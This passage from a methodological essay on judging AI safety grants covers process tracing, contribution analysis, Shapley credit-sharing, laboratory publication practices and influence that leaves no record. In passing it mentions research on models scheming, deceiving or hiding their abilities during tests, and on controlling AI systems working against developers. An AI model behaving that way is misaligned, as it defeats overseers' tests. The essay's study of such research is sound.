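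| Doubly decisive | A complete record of the drafting shows the report in use | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Under 0.01 |

The names of the tests are only rough labels. The strength of a finding depends on how likely it is if the claim is true, compared with how likely it is if the claim is false. By Befani's figures, that ratio is almost 5 to 1 for the shared drafts and about 2 to 1 for broad agreement, so the drafts support the claim more, even though they are only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

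### How the numbers go wrong

The easiest number to get wrong is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is false. A funder's staff know their own grantee's paper well and may not know of three others that recommend the same method. If the chance of a citation without influence were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the probability in the example would rise only to 0.49. Befani warns that evaluators also search harder for links with their favourite organisation, and suggests looking as hard for evidence that could refute a claim as for evidence that could confirm it.

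Testimony has a similar problem. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, explain that praise from someone with a stake in a project is weak evidence because the person would probably have praised it anyway. For example, a laboratory researcher who once worked with the charity might have a 0.95 probability of crediting its paper if the paper mattered and a 0.8 probability if it didn't. The researcher's testimony would then raise the probability that the paper mattered only from 0.3 to 0.34.

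The starting probability also affects the result. Given the original citation, a tracer who began at 0.1 would end at 0.5, and one who began at 0.5 would end at 0.9. Publishing both results is more honest than choosing a starting point in between. Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating*, based on one consultancy's experience, recommends fixing the chances before collecting any evidence, so that nobody can adjust them to suit it. A second finding as strong as the citation would raise the probability from 0.79 to 0.97, but only if it were independent of the first. An interview with the engineer who wrote the design note isn't independent of the note.

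A precise claim such as "the engineers used the paper's scoring rule in the monitor they introduced in March" is easier to test than "the charity influenced the laboratory". Nobody could disprove the second claim, because almost any contact would count as influence.

Rival explanations can also be true together. In his *2019 Addendum* to an earlier guide to process tracing, Collier (2019) recommends considering rivals that don't exclude one another. The Hugging Face attack may explain why OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, while the 2024 papers explain some of what it put in them. Strong evidence for the attack's role therefore doesn't count against the papers' influence.

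*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies this kind of reasoning to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Readers can easily mistake the resulting probability for a share of the credit. A probability of 0.79 that the paper shaped the method doesn't mean that the paper deserves 79% of the credit for it. An evaluator could be almost certain that the paper had a small influence, or think it merely possible that it had a large one.

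### Contribution analysis

Process tracing works best on one link at a time, whereas contribution analysis examines the whole chain from a programme to its results when nobody can run an experiment. John Mayne, who developed the method, sets out six steps in *Contribution Analysis*, his 2008 guide for the agricultural research initiative ILAC. Apollo's early donors could use these steps to ask whether their grants contributed to OpenAI's decision to let Apollo assess its models for scheming.

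1. *Set the question.* The donors ask whether their grants helped, and decide how sure they need to be. They list other influences, such as OpenAI's need to rebuild trust after the Hugging Face attack, and check whether grants of this size could plausibly have mattered.
2. *Write the theory of change.* The grants paid for staff, who became experts on scheming, and OpenAI then wanted that expertise. Each link needs an assumption and a risk. One risk is that OpenAI chose Apollo mainly because the two had already worked together.
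3. *Gather existing evidence.* This includes Apollo's accounts of its early funding, its published research and the terms of the agreement.
4. *Assemble the story and find its weak links.* The research is good evidence of expertise. The link from any one grant to Apollo's growth is weaker. Manifund's regrantors, for example, gave money only after Apollo had raised much more elsewhere.
5. *Look for more evidence on the weak links.* The donors could ask Apollo what it would have cut without their grants, and ask OpenAI which other assessors it considered.
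6. *Revise the story.* If it still has serious gaps, the donors return to the fourth step.

Mayne thinks an evaluator can reasonably infer a contribution when the theory is plausible, the planned work took place, the expected results followed, and other influences have been accounted for. He also describes a minimal version, which checks only the theory and the outputs. That can be enough for a vaccination programme, because earlier studies have shown that the vaccine works, but not for AI safety research, because nobody has shown that publishing a good paper reliably changes what laboratories do.

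Befani and Mayne describe a programme as one part of a "causal package". A programme that isn't sufficient by itself can still make a difference if it was an essential part of a package that was sufficient. Apollo's expertise might have been essential, for example, but it would have had no effect if OpenAI had been unwilling to let outsiders in. Befani and Mayne propose using contribution analysis to map the chain, then applying process-tracing tests to its links, because calling a link "strong" or "weak" is otherwise a loose judgement. Even this combined method doesn't measure the size of the contribution. Its main danger is that every step in the story can be plausible when the real cause is something the evaluator never considered.

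### How much time the grant gained

Researchers often make the same discovery independently, so without a grant, someone else would probably have done the work eventually. It is therefore more useful to ask how much sooner the work happened because of the grant than whether it would have happened at all.

Suppose a laboratory adopts a method in month 12. Without the grant, there is a 60% chance that it would have adopted the same method in month 18, after another team discovered it, and a 40% chance that it would have done so only in month 36. The expected gain is:

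0.6 × (18 − 12) + 0.4 × (36 − 12) = 3.6 + 9.6 = 13.2 months

The more likely outcome is a gain of only six months. But almost three quarters of the expected gain comes from the less likely case, a long delay, so the estimate depends mainly on how likely that delay is.

The calculation assumes that the research caused the adoption in month 12. If the probability of that is only 0.79, and the grant gained nothing otherwise, the expected gain falls from 13.2 months to about 10.4. The gain also falls if the method has a short useful life, as Cybench did. A method that becomes obsolete in month 24 can't gain more than 12 months, which by itself reduces the 13.2 months to 8.4.

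Months also differ in value. If the method could affect only one important decision, the timing of that decision matters more than the average:

| When the laboratory makes the decision | Chance that the method is available only because of the grant |
|---|---|
| Month 15 | 100% |
| Month 20 | 40% |
| Month 40 | 0% |

To estimate how much of an outcome to credit to a grant, a funder can check whether other funders turned the project down, whether the applicant planned to start later without the money, and whether rival teams published similar work. The two papers on inoculation prompting came out in the same month, so if either team had not published, the idea might have been delayed by only a few weeks. This estimate is uncertain, because a team that learns of a competitor may hurry, and an idea may spread faster when two teams report it.

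Each funder of those two papers could truthfully say that its own grant brought the result forward only a little. But if neither team had been funded, the result might have come much later.

### Double counting and the Shapley value

Suppose two foundations each give a grant to a project that a laboratory later uses. If the project needed both grants, each foundation can say that the outcome would not have happened without its grant, so together they claim the whole outcome twice. If either grant would have been enough, neither foundation made a difference by itself, so neither gets credit, even though their money plainly produced the outcome.

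Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a rule from game theory for dividing credit. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining, across every order in which the contributors could have joined. The table shows the calculation for foundations A and B, counting the whole outcome as 1.

| | Both grants necessary | Either grant sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first, then B | A adds 0, B adds 1 | A adds 1, B adds 0 |
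| B joins first, then A | B adds 0, A adds 1 | B adds 1, A adds 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
| Counterfactual claim | 1 each, 2 in total | 0 each, 0 in total |

Shapley values always add up to the whole outcome. Interchangeable contributors receive equal shares, and a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing. Sempere also values the fact that the order of contributions doesn't affect the shares, so a foundation can't get more credit by waiting until others have paid and then claiming that its own grant completed the project. His example of duplication is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

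Sempere argues that dividing credit by the Shapley value can improve decisions as well as records. In one of his examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If each donor takes credit for the whole joint outcome, both will choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each would get credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both would choose the separate projects.

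Critics reply that a donor choosing the next grant needs to know its marginal effect, or how much the world changes because of that grant. If the first donor has already paid for the joint project and can't get the money back, the second can produce 15 more units by joining or 10 by going elsewhere. Joining is better, but a simple use of the Shapley value would credit the second donor with only 7.5 units for it. Defenders of the Shapley value answer that money already committed should count as part of the background. That gives the right answer, but the Shapley value then equals the marginal effect because only one donor is still deciding.

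The problem can arise even when nobody has committed. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding a reliable test for deception, and that a test would be worth $10 million no matter how many teams found one. Each team costs $1.5 million, which could buy $1.5 million of benefit elsewhere. Two teams have a 75% chance of at least one success, and a third raises it to 87.5%. The third team therefore adds $1.25 million in expected benefit, less than the money could buy elsewhere. But its funder's Shapley value would be a third of $8.75 million, or about $2.9 million, so the grant would wrongly appear worthwhile.

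The critics are right about choosing grants, but cooperation is still a good reason to consider shares. Funders meet the same colleagues every year, and one that always waits for others to commit may find that they start waiting too. A funder can estimate the marginal effect when choosing grants, and use shares when several funders report on a joint success. It should also judge past grants by what it could have known at the time. If all three teams had succeeded, each funder's counterfactual credit would be zero in hindsight, even though funding two of them had been a good bet.

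The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but for about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies, all necessary. Similarly, SecureBio has grants from two funds that Jaan Tallinn supports, which could count as one contributor or two. If they count as two, each fund's share is a half when only the funds are counted, and a quarter when the researchers and the laboratory are counted as well, provided that all four were necessary.

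The calculation also requires more guesses than an ordinary counterfactual. With two funders, the analyst has to estimate what each would have achieved alone, and with ten there are 1,023 possible combinations to consider. For most grants, it is more informative to name the other funders and claim only a contribution than to give a precise share based on so many guesses.

### When the laboratory is also the funder

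OpenAI may end up using research it helped fund, because it gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. According to Business Today, OpenAI said the money simply increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. If so, its grant made a difference only to the projects that would otherwise have missed out. The fund's £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, if they use all of it, so OpenAI's money would pay for about 12. The fund hasn't said which ones those are. If OpenAI later adopted a method from one of the highest-ranked projects, that project would probably have been funded without OpenAI's money.

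Because OpenAI helps pay for the fund, its adoption of a method would also be weaker evidence that the research was good than adoption by a company that doesn't pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that helped pay for a project will try the resulting method with probability 0.6 if the method is good and 0.3 if it isn't, because the company's staff know about the project and want to justify the expense. A company that didn't pay will try it with probability 0.3 if it is good and 0.05 if it isn't. If the probability that the method is good starts at 0.3, a trial by the paying company raises it to 0.46, and a trial by the other company raises it to 0.72. The UK AI Security Institute could therefore learn more from a trial at Google DeepMind, which doesn't help pay for the fund, than from one at OpenAI.

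It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done without the fund. OpenAI said it gave money to support work outside any one company's plans, which suggests that it would not have done this research itself. But OpenAI is also least likely to adopt that kind of work soon. If it does adopt a method quickly, its own staff were probably already working on something close to it, and the fund may have sped up the method by only a few months.

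Dividing the credit is awkward because OpenAI could count as one contributor or two. A method might have needed OpenAI's grant, public money and the work of OpenAI's engineers. If OpenAI counts once, it and the public funders each get half the credit. If its grant and its engineers count separately, OpenAI gets two thirds. The simplest solution is to record OpenAI's payment and its use of the method separately.

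If OpenAI would have paid for a project in full, British government funding didn't cause the research, although it may have made the results available to other companies.

### Would laboratories and governments have acted the same anyway?

Sceptics doubt that AI safety grants have changed much. A company that sells AI to businesses has commercial reasons to monitor its models and study how they work, because it wants them to be reliable and its engineers to understand them. Sceptics also argue that governments would have noticed the technology's rapid progress without help from charities. Stories about machines turning on people have been popular since at least 1968, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* was released. Officials who announce new AI bodies often talk more about deepfakes and jobs than about catastrophe.

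Some of the evidence supports giving grants less credit. The Hugging Face attack would have given OpenAI enough reason to tighten its security even if Redwood and METR had never existed. Most of the tests CAISI uses are its own, and safety cases came from older industries.

The AI Safety Index found large gaps between the precautions taken by companies selling similar products, which is evidence that commercial pressure alone doesn't determine them. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in size, customers or national rules. The gaps are also better evidence for the influence of people who worry about AI safety than for the influence of grants. Several of Anthropic's founders had ties to the effective altruism movement, and they might have run the company much as they have even if no foundation had funded a safety test.

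The sceptics have more trouble explaining why laboratories borrow specific results. For example, OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment started from Betley's result. OpenAI's staff train models on narrow tasks all the time, so they might have discovered the effect themselves eventually, but commercial pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI studied it when it did. The sceptics are more persuasive about whether laboratories would have tested and monitored their models at all than about which methods the laboratories chose and when.

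A moderate sceptic could accept this and still expect small gains. In the earlier example, suppose that without the grant there was a 90% chance of adoption one month later, in month 13, and a 10% chance of a delay until month 36. The expected gain would be 3.3 months instead of 13.2, and 2.4 of the 3.3 would come from the 10% chance of a long delay. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often a good idea would have gone unused for years. Cases in which a funder rejected a proposal and nobody else took up the idea would help settle it, but funders rarely publish their rejections.

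A harsher criticism is that some of the gains did harm. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This made models better behaved but also much easier to sell. Critics argue that it sped up the race to build more powerful ones. If they are right, a grant that made such a method available a year earlier may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

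## Influence that leaves no public record

A funder can divide credit only for outcomes it knows about. Laboratories and governments sometimes use research without telling anyone, and they do this more with some kinds than others. A funder that counts only what it can see may therefore misjudge which kinds of work succeed.

### Six ways influence goes unseen

The examples in this table are invented.

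| Form | Example | Where evidence might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished internal work | Laboratory staff repeat a grantee's experiment and never write it up | The laboratory's files |
| Confidentiality terms | An evaluator finds a fault, the laboratory fixes it, and a contract stops both from discussing it | The evaluator's private report |
| Private advice | An official phones a researcher before redrafting a rule | Notes of the call |
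| Familiar ideas | Engineers use a method they learned from colleagues, without knowing who invented it | Older papers and training materials |
| A new way of seeing a problem | Managers start to ask whether a model could hide its abilities during a test | Planning documents from before and after |
| Actions not taken | A team drops a training method after reading that it could teach a model to deceive | The original plan, if anyone wrote it down |

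Staff who repeat an experiment or fix a fault know what they did, so someone tracing the research could in principle ask them. People who use a familiar idea may not know where it came from. Influence is even harder to trace when it prevents an action. If a team never considers a dangerous method because everyone already knows the research against it, there is no abandoned plan to find.

### What officials could remember

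Carol Weiss, who studied how American officials use social science, described seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Two of them resemble what funders hope to trace. One is the knowledge-driven model, in which basic research leads to applied research and then to a product. Weiss thought this was rare in social science. The other is the problem-solving model, in which research helps officials make a decision they face. She thought this needed an unlikely combination of circumstances, including a well-defined decision, clear findings that arrived in time, and no strong opposing political interests.

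The other five are less direct. Policymakers may draw on researchers alongside journalists, planners and interest groups. People who have already taken a side may use research to support it. An agency may use research tactically, to deflect criticism or borrow a researcher's prestige. Research and policy may both follow the intellectual fashions of their time. In the fifth, which Weiss called enlightenment, concepts gradually spread and change how people think about an issue. She thought most social research influenced policy this way.

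Citations are a poor guide to several kinds of research use. An agency may cite research prominently for tactical reasons without changing anything it does. Research may also change an official's whole view of a problem and never be cited.

Weiss and two colleagues had also interviewed 155 senior officials at mental health agencies and asked whether they consciously used social science in their jobs. Weiss (1980), in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion*, sorted the answers:

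| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Never | 11% |
| Not consciously | 22% |
| Yes, but with no description of how | 10% |
| Yes, with general uses, such as keeping up with the field | 50% |
| Yes, with specific uses | 7% |

Only about 11 people gave specific uses, even though the interviewers pressed for them. One, a federal official, said that evidence on treating alcoholics had led his institute to emphasise outpatient care. A tracer would conclude that 7% of the officials used research if only answers like this counted, compared with 67% if every "yes" did. Some officials may have said yes out of politeness. Weiss was suspicious of the positive answers at first, but the detail in the interviews convinced her that most were honest.

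She also found that many policies have no moment of decision. They build up through small steps taken in many offices by staff who draw on what they already know. In such cases, the "change in decision" a tracer looks for has no date, and nobody can say which research the staff considered.

Later work on social policy fits this picture. In a study described in the William T. Grant Foundation's *Toward a Research Agenda for Understanding and Improving the Use of Research Evidence* (2015), almost all of the 65 influential leaders consulted said that research played a part in decisions, but they rarely called it a primary factor. The sample was small and self-selected. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the common image of a lone decision-maker who has a question, searches for studies and applies the answer. Laboratory engineers probably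 fit that image better than officials do, since engineers often look for a technique to solve a defined problem. The managers who decide which problems matter may be more like Weiss's officials.

### Ideas too familiar to cite

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for when a discovery becomes such common knowledge that people stop citing it. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

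Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often this happens. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper clearly referred to a discovery but didn't cite the work that introduced it. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the text around each citation in about a million papers.
2. They used a topic model, software that finds words and documents that tend to occur together, to match phrases with the papers cited near them.
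3. They kept a phrase as a "catchphrase" only if it pointed to one topic with a probability above 95%. "Quantum discord" passed easily, because 1,916 of its 1,919 appearances belonged to the same topic.
4. They counted the papers that used a catchphrase without citing any of the topic's founding papers.

Across 343 topics in physics, founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, so counting only ordinary citations missed about half the credit. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. Meng and colleagues call these figures provisional because they had to divide each topic's hidden citations among its founding papers. They also found that, among papers that mention a topic, the chance of citing the original work falls by about 20% over 20 years.

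An AI safety funder can't simply double its grantees' citation counts to account for hidden citations, however. The founding papers averaged 434 ordinary citations, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers in the collection, and few grantees write anything so famous. The study is more useful as a guide to searching. In three of the four topics examined most closely, about 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited a review or other work that cited the founding paper. Someone tracing influence can find many of these by following citations one step further. It also helps to search for the name other people use for an idea, because almost four fifths of the founding papers did not have their catchphrase in the title or abstract.

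The gap can be much larger for shared resources. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) examined 500 biobanks, which store biological samples and health data for many research teams. On average, a biobank's scientific reach was 13 times its citation count, though some had few hidden citations. Benchmarks are also shared resources, but laboratories usually report a score under the benchmark's name, so the use of benchmarks is probably easier to see.

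These studies searched published text, so they could not detect private use. Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen came closer to detecting it in *Lens or Prism?* (2013), which compared the citations in firms' patents with survey answers from the firms' research managers about their use of university and government research. The citations reflected published knowledge but tended to miss knowledge that came through private contacts and contracts, and knowledge that firms used in their own basic research. Firms' strategies for patenting and citing further distorted the record. Roach and Cohen concluded that patent citations could substantially understate how much public research helps firms innovate.

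Managers' memories are imperfect too, so the survey isn't a perfect standard. But outside evaluators also work with AI laboratories through contracts and private contacts, so the evaluators' influence is the kind that citations are most likely to miss.

### What AI companies keep to themselves

A former OpenAI employee told the news site Transformer that the company's publication review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the review also affected which projects people were willing to start, because they didn't want to spend months on work they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much,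 much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

This testimony is anonymous and comes from one or two people. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the safety research done outside the companies. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI until 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought that would be harder now. If the former employees are right, the published record is biased as well as incomplete, because a laboratory that tries an outside safety method would be more likely to publish a reassuring result than an alarming one.

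Google DeepMind also made it harder to publish research by adding vetting and bureaucracy, according to a Financial Times report based on seven current and former scientists and relayed in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers could not appear at all, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate one another, and the rules they describe weren't specifically about safety research. Still, someone checking for uses of research two years after a grant would miss any from the last six months that fell under such an embargo.

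Companies also have better reasons not to publish their work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They warned that unpublished work could be a significant gap in their data. A method that makes a model both safer and more capable could help competitors or foreign governments, and details of a safeguard could help attackers defeat it. Some researchers may just not want to write a paper.

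These reasons apply more to some subjects than to others. Delaney and colleagues thought companies could publish research on the inner workings of models with little difficulty, but had more reason to keep quiet about some defences against attacks. The 80 papers included 19 on the inner workings of models, but by mid-2024 the companies had published none in the category of controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. The lack of papers doesn't show whether their staff were trying such methods, or whether grantees had influenced them.

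### Four successes and one

Suppose a funder makes ten grants for benchmarks and ten to people who advise laboratories privately. Half of each group's work gets used, but outsiders can see 80% of the uses of benchmarks and only 20% of the uses of advice.

| | Benchmark grants | Advisory grants |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made | 10 | 10 |
| Used | 5 | 5 |
| Used, and visible to the funder | 4 | 1 |
| Used, but not visible | 1 | 4 |

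The funder sees four successes from benchmarks and one from advice, and concludes that benchmarks are four times as likely to succeed. If it divides its next 20 grants in the same proportion, 16 will go to benchmarks and four to advice. It can then expect 6.4 visible successes from benchmarks and 0.4 from advice, so the round after that would have about 19 benchmark grants and one advisory grant, even though advice worked just as often as benchmarks.

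At these visibility rates, even if laboratories used all ten advisory grants, the funder would see only two successes, compared with four for benchmarks. If it divided its next 20 grants in that proportion, about 13 would go to benchmarks and seven to advice. The funder's annual report would then show an improvement, with visible successes rising from 6 to 6.6, even though the number of grants that laboratories actually used would fall from 15 to 13.5.

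Grantees can make this worse by favoring work that leaves a public record. An adviser who knows that the funder counts public mentions may publish a criticism that the laboratory would have taken more seriously in private. A researcher who could either advise a laboratory privately or build a benchmark may choose the benchmark.

Nobody has measured what share of uses is visible for different kinds of AI safety research, so funders cannot reliably estimate total successes by dividing the visible ones by that share. The method gives the right answer here, since 4 ÷ 0.8 and 1 ÷ 0.2 both equal 5, but it is unreliable for small numbers even when the shares are known. If laboratories use five advisory grants and each use has a 20% chance of being visible, the funder has a 33% chance of seeing none and estimating zero, and a 20% chance of seeing two and estimating ten.

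A funder can more safely compare advisory grants with one another, and benchmarks with other benchmarks. It still has to decide how much to spend on each kind of work, and visible successes can't settle that. It could use its theory of change to set the split for several years, so that one year's traces don't determine the next year's budget.

### Four ways to look for missing traces

A funder could pay an independent researcher to interview laboratory staff in confidence about what had changed in their team's work and why, and to report the results without names. This could uncover unpublished experiments and abandoned plans. However, employees may have signed agreements that forbid them to discuss either, and in a small field a description of someone's project can be enough to identify them. Interviewees may also misremember the research. In a policy-brief study described by On Think Tanks,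 more than half of the participants shared the findings, but many later could not recall the main message accurately, and some remembered the opposite of what the brief had said. An interviewer should therefore ask what the research found as well as whether it mattered.

Surveys can reach more people. They should begin with an open question, such as "Which outside research changed your team's work in the past year?", and only then show a list of papers. Answers to the open question will favour famous and recent work, but they are unlikely to include research that made no impression. A list helps people remember, but it also encourages them to tick anything that sounds familiar. Including an invented paper gives a rough measure of how often they do so. Suppose that, of 100 staff, eight name a grantee's paper without help, 35 tick it on the list, and 15 tick the invented paper. Then 35 is clearly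 too high, and a figure nearer 20 is more believable. Weiss's results suggest that many people will leave the open question blank even when research has influenced them.

Grantees could also keep dated records of what they advised, to whom, and what they expected the recipient to do without the advice. If they deposit each record with the funder or a third party, nobody can rewrite it later. A record can prove that the advice came before a change, but not that the advice caused it. The records also have to include ignored advice, so that readers can judge how many successes to expect by chance. If an adviser makes 40 recommendations and a laboratory would have had a 10% chance of doing each one anyway, about four will appear to have succeeded even if the advice had no effect. Some officials may speak less freely if the adviser keeps records.

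The fourth remedy is to negotiate disclosure when a laboratory gives an outside evaluator access. The terms could require the laboratory to state which findings it acted on and when, even if the findings stay secret. A laboratory that doesn't need a particular evaluator can refuse, and one that agrees may describe routine changes as responses to the evaluator's advice. This remedy also doesn't cover ideas that reach the laboratory through papers or conversations.

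Funders and grantees have tried only parts of these remedies for AI safety work. Manifund, Coefficient Giving and Scott Alexander report no confidential interviews with laboratory staff in their reviews. MATS has surveyed its alumni, but it asked them directly about MATS's contribution. Public comments such as Apollo's submission to NIST are dated records of advice, though such records would be most useful for private advice. Disclosure terms have gone furthest, because Apollo is allowed to explain how OpenAI's removals weaken its case, but these terms cover Apollo's findings, not whether OpenAI acts on them.

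### Claims that anyone could make

Once a funder accepts that influence can leave no public record, it can claim such influence for every grant. A grantee with no citations, no adopted methods and no edits to a law can always say that it influenced private discussions. Nobody can disprove this, even if the grantee had no influence at all.

In the example of the 20 grants, six benchmark grants left no trace, and laboratories had used one of them (17%). Nine advisory grants left no trace, and laboratories had used four (44%). The funder had initially given both kinds of grant a 50% chance of being used. The absence of a trace is therefore strong evidence that a benchmark was not used and weak evidence that advice was not used. It is never evidence of use, so a funder that treats it as a sign of discreet success is mistaken.

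Suppose a charity tells its funder that private advice persuaded a laboratory not to give a new model unrestricted internet access. To deserve belief, the claim should come with:

- *A specific change.* The charity names the team, the original plan and the date on which it changed.
- *Earlier evidence of the advice.* A dated copy exists from before the change, along with the charity's other recommendations to the same laboratory.
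- *A witness with little to gain.* Someone who knew the original plan, and who doesn't work for the charity or its funder, explains to an independent reviewer why it changed.
- *A reason for the silence.* If the charity says that a contract prevents publication, the reviewer can read the contract.
- *An answer to the obvious alternative.* If another model had misused its internet access that week, the charity explains why the incident wasn't reason enough.

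The public need not see all of the evidence, but a reviewer independent of the charity and the funder should. The reviewer could then publish a short statement confirming that the evidence exists and describing how strong it is. Research may also influence how people think without leading to a single identifiable change. In that case, the reviewer could compare planning documents from before and after the research appeared, but the claim of influence should be more modest.

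If a claim lacks this support, the funder should record the grant's influence as unknown. Counting it as a failure would repeat the bias against work that is hard to see, and whoever tells the best story would benefit if the funder counted it as a success. The same reviewer should also ask whether the grant's influence was harmful. Weiss warned that enlightenment spreads wrong ideas as well as right ones, and a charity has little reason to report private advice that led a laboratory to weaken a safeguard.
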